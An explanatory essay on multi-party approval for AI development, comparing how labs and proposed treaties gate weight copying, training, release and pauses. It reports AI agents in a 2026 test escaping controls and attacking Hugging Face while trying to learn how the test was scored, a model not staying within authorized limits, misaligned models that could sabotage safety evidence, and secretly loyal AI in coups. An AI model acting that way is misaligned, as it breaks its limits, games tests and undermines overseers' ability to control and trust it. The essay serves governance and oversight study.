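Some of the rules are enforced technically, such as by a computer that will not release a file until a second employee consents. Others require an executive to sign off, which works only if the staff wait for the approval. The frameworks also give a role to many advisers, but they are not approvers because an executive may reject their recommendations.

### Copying the weights

Copying a model's weights is the AI action most like turning a launch key. One employee could do it, it can't be undone if the copy leaks, and few people have a legitimate reason to do it often.

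In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans under which no employee would keep permanent, high-level access to its models' weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get approval from another employee. Access would then be temporary and as narrow as possible. The time limit matters because someone with permanent access would need a colleague's approval only once. Anthropic introduced the protections in May 2025 under the name ASL-3 and listed two-party authorization for high-risk operations among them. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company promises to maintain or improve these protections, though the details may change.

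OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. It lists multi-party approval as one example of how OpenAI controls access to unreleased weights, but OpenAI doesn't say how many people must approve, who they are or which operations need their consent. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets security levels for weights but doesn't name approvers, and xAI's August 2025 framework promises security strong enough to stop a motivated non-state thief.

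The number of possible approvers matters as well as the number of approvals. Suppose any of 200 employees can approve a colleague's request, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being willing to help a thief. A thief on the staff who could safely ask all the others would find an accomplice 18% of the time. If only five colleagues could approve, the chance would be 0.5%. A real thief risks exposure with every person he asks, but a small pool is still safer.

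In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the people its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that the main danger at that level was many people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft of the model. That is a fair argument about amateurs seeking help with a weapon, but it does not apply to a hostile government that wants one copy for itself.

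Two-party control also doesn't protect against an executive who orders two employees to make a copy. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers across the industry restrict the ability of all staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around rules on internal use. This would be the kind of check Harold Hering was looking for. However, Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour, which would detect misuse but might not prevent it.

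### Releasing a model

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Together they approve a "risk report", in which company experts assess the harm its models could do and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months rather than with each release, but the officer also approves "relevant" decisions about developing or deploying models.

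The chief executive and the officer then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. Normally neither body has to consent, but both must approve the report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

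Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Approvers may therefore now consent to a model they consider dangerous in absolute terms, which makes the board's and the trust's consent more important in these cases.

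But the policy doesn't say who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role". If the chief executive and the officer decide, they can avoid the extra approvals by justifying the decision on other grounds. The exceptions in the bills to restrict nuclear first use have a similar weakness. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based on" marginal risk. That would cover many more decisions than the wording of version 3.4 does.

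The trust has even less power over the policy itself. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The board therefore doesn't need consent from the trust to abolish the trust's right to approve a risk report, although the trust could use its power over board seats to resist.

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more openly. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The advisory group has no veto, but OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris that the board committee could delay a release until the company had resolved its safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October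 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms that let the committee halt a release even if the model met the company's risk limits.

A committee that can stop a release is a weaker check than one whose approval is required, because the first has to notice the problem and act. Suppose a committee would refuse 90% of the harmful releases it examined closely, but examines only one release in five that way. It would stop 18% of harmful releases. If every release needed its approval after a close review, it would stop 90%.

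OpenAI tightened its procedures after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would revise its framework. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether a model could go through both reviews without either body looking at it.

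The quality of a review also depends on who gathers the evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Either way, if an executive, an advisory group and a board committee all read the same staff report, they share its mistakes, as the crews at Minot shared a wrong schedule.

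Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework gives the decision to internal committees, which judge whether the written case for a model's safety is adequate. Meta's February 2025 framework leaves it to a leadership team that can approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. In xAI's framework, each major risk has an "owner" responsible for reducing it, but the owner cannot necessarily veto a release.

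### Using a model inside the company

Fewer people can use a model deployed internally than one released to the public, but staff may give it access that no customer would get. After OpenAI approves a model for internal use, employees can connect it to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November announcement.

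Outsiders also find out later, if at all. Anthropic's risk reports cover an internal model only if it could pose risks from sabotage or automated research well beyond those of models in earlier reports. The company then has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the next risk report must discuss how it decided to deploy the model. Readers can criticize the decision but cannot affect it. OpenAI's May framework covers internal use only "in some cases". In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could speed up AI research.

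Misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, are another reason to require several approvers before internal use. Anthropic warns that such a model might interfere with the training of later models and with the evidence people use to judge their safety. One model could then mislead every approver at once, so at least one approver should rely on tests and records that the model could not have altered.

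### Starting or enlarging a training run

Training does less immediate harm than release, but it creates weights that someone could steal, and a model can misbehave during training. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the behaviour that succeeds. The documents are based on the safety case, a detailed argument from evidence of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still writing the rules. A safety document doesn't itself approve a run, so somebody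 must also have the power to read it and refuse approval.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer decide on development plans as well as deployment. The company has also promised to delay development in certain situations, such as when it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

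A training rule also has to define when a run begins and how much larger it can grow before it needs new approval. If only new runs need approval, a team can keep extending an old one. It would be safer for approvers to authorize a fixed amount of computing and review the results before allowing more. This is practical because a run can stop and later resume from a saved copy.

The trigger could also depend on what the model can do. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other tests, in a proposal for shared industry limits. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated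 its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A developer could cross the limit without knowing it, or deny having crossed it.

### Changing a live model: the case of Grok

A chatbot follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given before the user's question. Changing a sentence in the prompt takes minutes, needs no new training and can affect millions of conversations. In 2025, such changes went wrong three times with Grok, the chatbot xAI runs on the social network X.

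In February, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. Then on 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company said somebody, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorized change at about 3:15 a.m. and had circumvented its review process for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, monitor its answers around the clock and prevent staff from changing prompts without review.

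In the May incident, the system failed to enforce an existing review rule and accepted an unreviewed change. The promised fix was the right one because it would build the rule into the software.

It did not prevent the next failure, in July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. The company blamed an update to another part of the software, which had added old instructions to the prompt and stayed live for 16 hours. Reviewing edits to the main prompt would not necessarily catch a change made elsewhere in the software. Approvers need to see the complete instructions the model will receive, and preferably some of its answers.

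Safeguards need the same protection as prompts. Anthropic says that after describing a safeguard in a risk report, it will either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes, usually in a later report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. This allows quick repairs, but the company could also weaken a safeguard and tell the public months later. A better rule would let one person strengthen a safeguard but require two to weaken it.

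### Pausing and restarting work

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch the company's most capable models during training and testing with tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

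The work therefore stops if there is doubt or no response. That is sensible here, since a needless pause wastes some computing time, while a real breach could spread to other companies' systems. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses.

Speed is the weak point. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in its monitors, so an hour could pass before anyone has to stop anything. IT之家 reported that the company has since built a "Control Room" that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. In the slowest case, the switch would account for about 1% of the total time and people for the rest. OpenAI doesn't say whether one of the three teams can order a pause if the other two object, or whether the monitors can stop the work themselves.

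It also does not name anyone who must approve a restart. After the July breach, it reviewed its paused work item by item, and after another agent got past its network controls on 20 September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. These pauses were substantial, but a company that wrote down who can end a pause would find it easier to resist pressure from its own research teams, which lose time every day the pause lasts.

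Anthropic says in its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. According to InfoCom, the company delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks in 2026 and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Ordinary employees have no power to stop work, but at least 200 of them see each full risk report, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member.

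### Two approval bodies that lost control

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before either company deployed them. In principle it resembled the British and American keys to the Thor missiles, since its members answered to different employers. In late 2022, however, Microsoft did not wait for the board's approval before testing an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India.

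Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft could run the tests without that review because it already had the model and no lock like the one on the Thor warheads prevented its use.

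OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Approvals should therefore go into a record that every approver can read, so that nobody has to rely on a report from the person who wants to proceed.

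A year later, on 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the board's strongest power and removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal authority, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed him. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four kept a seat on the new board.

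The episode suggests that a board cannot restrain a chief executive whom the staff and investors want to keep, though this board made its decision hard to support by giving almost no public explanation. The employees also had a financial interest in the outcome, because a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion was at risk. A law firm later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

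Stopping a single release for a stated reason would threaten fewer people's jobs and savings than removing a popular chief executive. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's safety committee would fail to enforce a delay. But it suggests that the committee should explain its reasons to the staff early, and that legal rights give an approver less power if the people who carry out the decision can all quit.

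### Approvers from outside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations that study AI safety or the inner workings of models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

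Each firm has a limited task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports.

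The assessors can report problems but cannot block or delay anything, and even their right to report is limited. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which at least lets readers know that information is missing.

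Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objected that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Von Arx's criticism is persuasive because an assessor who must ask OpenAI before talking to most of its staff has less access than an employee. But the assessors can use unreleased models, source code and training data, which gives them a much better basis for disagreeing with OpenAI than a published report would.

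Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers a similar role. They must have no financial ties to Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They have 30 days to comment publicly, but the company may decide before they finish. Anthropic must arrange a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model can automate AI research and the published risk report leaves out important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare on their own that a report leaves out too much. This one-of-four rule is sensible because an unnecessary review does little harm.

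Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary. The auditor can therefore report on a company but has no legal power under the accord to delay a release. A board committee can block a release only if the company gives it that authority. OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as part of its commitments under the accord.

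State law can require an audit, as in Illinois's SB 315. An auditor with legal backing can insist on seeing evidence, and a developer might delay a release to avoid a bad finding, but the auditor still cannot refuse consent. States can also sue. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he called a "loss of control" of its systems. A judge can order a company to change its conduct, but only after someone sues.

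The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's permission before a release, so it can normally veto a model only after the model is available. That works if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but would achieve little if thousands of people had downloaded its weights.

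The US government relies mainly on persuasion. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and its findings may convince a company to delay a release. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required an export licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The rule would have let officials block these transfers, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind it.

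### Present approvers and who can override them

Most of the approvers in the table work for the developer or sit on its board.

| Action | Who approves it at present | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Copying unreleased weights | At Anthropic, a second employee for high-risk operations; at OpenAI, an unstated number of people | Executives who can change the access rules |
| Starting or enlarging a training run | At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; at OpenAI, the company's leadership, which is still writing rules for safety documents | The company's board |
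| Internal deployment | At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer for "relevant" decisions; at OpenAI, unnamed staff through a safety review | The chief executive or the board |
| External release | At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer, plus the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major role; at OpenAI, the leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; at Google DeepMind, internal committees; at Meta, a leadership team | OpenAI's board committee can delay or halt a release; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU after release |
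| Changing a live model's instructions or safeguards | At xAI, a reviewer for changes to prompts; at Anthropic, no named approver, but a promise to report noteworthy changes | Executives; in the EU, the Commission if the change creates a serious risk |
| Pausing work | At OpenAI, the safety, security and research teams after an urgent alert; at Anthropic, the company's leadership | The chief executive or the board |
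| Restarting work | No named approver at OpenAI or Anthropic | The board |

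## Testing the case for multi-party approval of AI training and deployment

Most people who now approve AI training and deployment work for the company whose plans they judge. Whether more approvers would help depends on whether the party at fault is an employee acting alone, a chief executive whose subordinates are the other approvers, a company whose staff all share a mistake, or an AI agent that never asks permission.

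### A rogue employee and a rogue chief executive

An approval rule protects best against a single employee, who has to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague if the equipment enforces the rule. The rule must also cover small steps that add up, so any limit should apply to each person's total use. If a company requires a second approval only for jobs that use more than 1% of its computing power, an employee could submit 20 jobs at 0.9% each and control 18% of it. Approval should also require a physical action, such as touching a security key. Otherwise, an employee who directs AI agents might get one agent to approve another's request.

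A chief executive can get harmful requests approved without deceiving anyone if the other approvers depend on him for their jobs. Suppose a subordinate who would normally refuse 90% of harmful requests refuses only 30% when the chief executive is asking. If two such subordinates must both consent, 49% of his harmful requests pass. With six, about 12% pass. A single outsider who refuses 90% would let through 10%, slightly fewer than the six subordinates together.

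Advanced AI could make this problem worse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people trying to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, who could refuse. AI systems might do that work and be loyal to one person. The loyalty could be open, or someone could secretly train it into a model that seems neutral until the person it serves needs it. A leader might also gain a decisive advantage by restricting the most capable model to a small group.

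The argument made by Davidson and his co-authors applies to approval rules because staff can restrain a chief executive only while the company needs them. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave. Staff who opposed a chief executive could make the same threat, but it would be less effective if AI did most of their work. Davidson and his co-authors want models to refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own leaders, seize power, and want outsiders to test models for hidden loyalties. An approval rule similarly needs at least one approver whom the chief executive can neither dismiss nor replace with software.

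### A company that is wrong as a whole

Everyone in a company may believe that a dangerous model is safe, or that releasing it is better than letting a rival release one first. Adding approvers from the same company then achieves little, and only an outsider is likely to see the mistake.

Even a company with excellent internal rules controls only its own projects. Suppose that five developers each consider a harmful project, and that each independently lets it through 10% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

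1 − 0.9^5 = 41%.

If all five adopt a stricter rule that lets only 1% of harmful projects through, the chance falls to 4.9%. If one of them keeps its old rule, the chance is 13.5%. If that developer instead approves half of all harmful projects, the other four can reduce the chance only from 67% to 52% by adopting the stricter rule.

Competition also affects who loses when a developer refuses a good project. Suppose the stricter rule is the 2-of-2 rule described earlier, which blocks 19% of good projects. All five developers would refuse the same good project only about once in 4,000 times, so the public would nearly always get it from one of them. A company that refused it would lose the business, which gives each company a reason to loosen its rule.

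A single approval body for the whole industry would remove that temptation. If the five developers' projects were similar enough for one decision to cover them all, a joint 2-of-2 rule would let the harmful project through 1% of the time instead of 4.9%. But if the joint body wrongly refused a good project, no other developer could offer it, so the public would lose 19% of good projects. Sharing approval across companies therefore protects better against harmful projects but blocks many more good ones from reaching the public, and it makes the approvers' judgment more important.

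### An AI agent that never asks

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills, the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. It attributes the incident mainly to a research model it had never released.

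The agents do not seem to have intended to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR, which studied the agents' messages, later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. It found that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents joined the attack.

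An approval rule could not have given anyone the chance to refuse this attack, because the agents never requested permission for it. The other 500 or so agents did not take part, but their abstention did nothing to stop it. Counting copies of one model as separate approvers would also be unwise, since whatever misleads one copy may mislead them all.

People could have intervened earlier. CyberScoop (2026) reported that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months beforehand. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. A second approver who knew about those signs would have had good grounds to refuse further tests with reduced safeguards, but might have agreed after seeing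 only the test plan.

The power to stop the tests was also of little use while nobody knew anything was wrong. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI realized only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Outside investigators could examine only part of what happened. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June, which are more useful for judging whether an independent approver would have stopped the tests in time.

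### How much time approval takes

Reviews before release have taken from days to months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had been given six months to evaluate GPT-4 but only days for some of OpenAI's newer models. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were not discovered until two months into testing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. It began releasing the model on 3 September, less than four weeks later.

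None of these figures separates the time spent on testing from the time spent waiting for a decision. If the testing is necessary anyway, an approval rule adds only the waiting. If each approver takes two weeks on average to answer, then under the simple model of reply times used earlier, it would take an average of 12 days for two of the three approvers to answer and 26 days for all three.

The 2026 pauses show that developers can interrupt work on frontier models and resume it later. In August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in training its latest models for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, but still began releasing Astra six days later. Anthropic said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These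 pauses were in addition to OpenAI's 11-day halt after the September incident and Anthropic's six-week delay to new training.

In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. A company facing strong competition was therefore willing to withhold a finished product on safety grounds.

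But in each case one company decided alone to stop and restart its own work, so the pauses don't show how quickly rival companies or governments would reach a joint decision. Several of them also followed an incident that had embarrassed the company, whereas an approval rule is supposed to work before an incident happens. A real test of joint approval would be a case in which an outside approver refused to allow the release of a model that its developer badly wanted to release.

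### What delay costs

Opponents of joint approval argue that people lose out every month a good model stays unreleased. A model that finds security flaws, for example, could help hospitals and power companies fix them before attackers get similar tools. If a one-month review delays benefits worth $5 billion, it has to prevent at least that much expected harm, such as by cutting the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. Most of the disagreement about delay is over how likely such a disaster is, since people who think AI might cause human extinction consider this test easy to pass and those who find such fears fanciful do not.

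Opponents also warn that careful developers would lose their lead to careless ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. One 30-day review would use up a sixth of a lead that size, and three would use up half, if the developer stopped all other work during the reviews and its rivals kept working.

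A developer can continue other research while outsiders examine a finished model, so a release review should set it back less than this. A lead is also valuable partly because it leaves time for precautions, and a careful developer that never uses that time is not much safer than the rival it fears. The objection is stronger against long or repeated halts in training, which directly delay the next model.

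A member of Scher's team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answers the objection about careless rivals in a post for the institute. The team member concedes that if only some countries join an agreement, the most cautious slow down "while the reckless race ahead", and proposes keeping the necessary chips from countries that stay out. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips. Countries that joined would get access to shared computing power, and those that refused would face trade restrictions and, as a last resort, sabotage of their projects.

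This could plausibly slow a small country, but only if both the United States and China take part. It also risks retaliation from a state whose data centre has been sabotaged. The reply therefore works best when approval already covers the strongest competitors, but careful developers have the least to fear in that case.

### Approval by several companies or governments

Proposals for sharing approval more widely range from a regulator's permit to a treaty that bans frontier training. In the lightest version, a national regulator would have to approve each frontier training run, much as regulators approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests introducing this requirement gradually, along with a second approval decision before release. Companies that refused oversight would lose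 access to large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield thinks the requirement would burden few companies, because only five to ten can afford frontier runs and each does one or two a year.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) proposed chips with a shared "start switch" for very large computing jobs. The chips would run such a job only if every designated party, such as a regulator, an independent auditor or an international body, had signed it cryptographically. This is an n-of-n rule, so each party would have a veto. Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and said that only extreme risks might justify it.

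They compared the switch to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which they described as requiring several authorized people. That is only partly right, because these links check for a code, which one official may hold. Requiring separate signatures for each job would be a stricter form of joint control.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that would check the chip's work against a set of rules. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Several technical problems remain, and early versions might be less secure.

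A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes how governments could use these chips to veto one another's projects. In the simplest version, each group of states could disable much of the others' computing power by withholding an operating licence. A narrower version, which would be harder to build, would let them veto only large new deployments or training runs that advance the state of the art. The chips could also block the transfer of a model's weights to unapproved machines.

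*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, outlines a joint project instead of a veto over separate ones. The project would try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Its structure comes from Intelsat, an international satellite organization founded in 1964. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

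The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, including deployment and the release of weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would together hold 15% of the shares. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67%, just over the two-thirds threshold. The examples of major decisions do not include starting a training run, so the United States could apparently do that alone.

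Two physical safeguards would support these rules. Each founder's leaders would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, and the founders would split the encrypted weights so that six of them had to cooperate to unlock a model. Both are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeds. But half of the data centres would be in the United States, where its forces could seize the equipment. Whoever controlled a machine while it was running the model might also be able to copy the unlocked weights.

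The shutdown switches would also carry a high risk of wrongful refusal. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of needlessly stopping the project in a given year, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of them did. The plan has another drawback for people worried about the speed of AI development, because the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The plan's author would tentatively accept AGI arriving sooner in return for more control over it. Forethought's earlier paper, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, does not go as far as claiming that a multilateral project is the right approach.

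The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues goes furthest. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until it is safe to do so. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and leave those below 10²² alone. For runs between these limits, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. This is a 2-of-2 rule for governments, like the British and American keys to the Thor missiles.

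The joint approval would therefore cover only medium-sized runs. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, 20 times the upper limit, so today's frontier training would be illegal even if the inspectors approved of it. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and order a pause if a model showed worrying behaviour.

| Proposal | Who would hold the keys | What starting work would require | Who could stop it |
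|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's permit | A national regulator | The regulator's approval | The regulator |
| Shared start switch | Regulators, auditors or an international body | Every keyholder's signature | Any keyholder, before the job starts |
| Veto through chips | Groups of states | No group withholding its licence | Any group |
| Intelsat-style project | Nine founding countries | A majority of votes, or a two-thirds rule for major decisions | Any founder with access to a shutdown switch |
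| Draft treaty | The United States and China | Written approval from both countries' inspectors | The technical body, unless either country vetoes the pause |

### Deadlock, capture and evasion

Rules that require unanimous consent are prone to deadlock. If American and Chinese inspectors each independently approved 90% of good training runs, 81% would go ahead. If rivalry or retaliation over some other dispute led each inspector to approve only half of the other country's good runs, while still approving 90% of those at home, the figure would fall to 45%. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that giving many parties a veto has blocked desirable projects in other fields, even ones that served the vetoing parties' own goals.

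Deadlock can work against caution. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits on training immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it. Each country could also veto the technical body's decisions. The veto apparently covers pause orders, in which case one government could restart a run that the experts had stopped. A safer treaty would let either government keep a pause in force for a limited time, and would require both to agree before ending it early.

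Capture occurs when an approver serves some interest other than the one the rule is meant to protect. A regulator's staff may hope for jobs at the companies they oversee, or may rely on them for technical advice. A rival company or country may refuse a safe project because it wants time to catch up. Some designs depend on such self-interest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects states that are behind in AI to use the veto to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. That might keep the peace, but an approver bargaining for technology may well consent to a dangerous model if offered enough in return.

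Approvers also need information that developers want to hide. The draft treaty would let international staff examine all the code and data for a monitored run, under supervision, and would forbid them from taking data away, but they could still remember good ideas they saw. Cryptographers may find ways to prove facts about a run, such as its size, without revealing how it works, but approvers who judge a model's safety will probably need to see more.

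Anyone determined to evade the rule could use equipment that does not enforce it. A developer willing to break the rules openly would train on ordinary chips, and a government could report some of its chips as lost and move them to a secret site. Restrictions built into every new chip would make this harder, because a smuggled chip would still block forbidden work, but they would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

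The draft treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Cheating with so few chips would be slow, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. The researchers would therefore also ban some AI research, though they admit that such bans are controversial and normally a bad idea.

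### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

AI training and the production of nuclear material both need scarce, expensive equipment that governments can trace. Belfield notes that the goods controlled by nuclear exporters each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. Governments could therefore enforce an approval rule through the chip supply chain, although chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

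The comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down once a model has been trained. Someone who steals a weapon design still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, whereas stolen weights are a finished product that the thief can copy and run with far less computing power than training required. Weights therefore need rules as strict as those on training.

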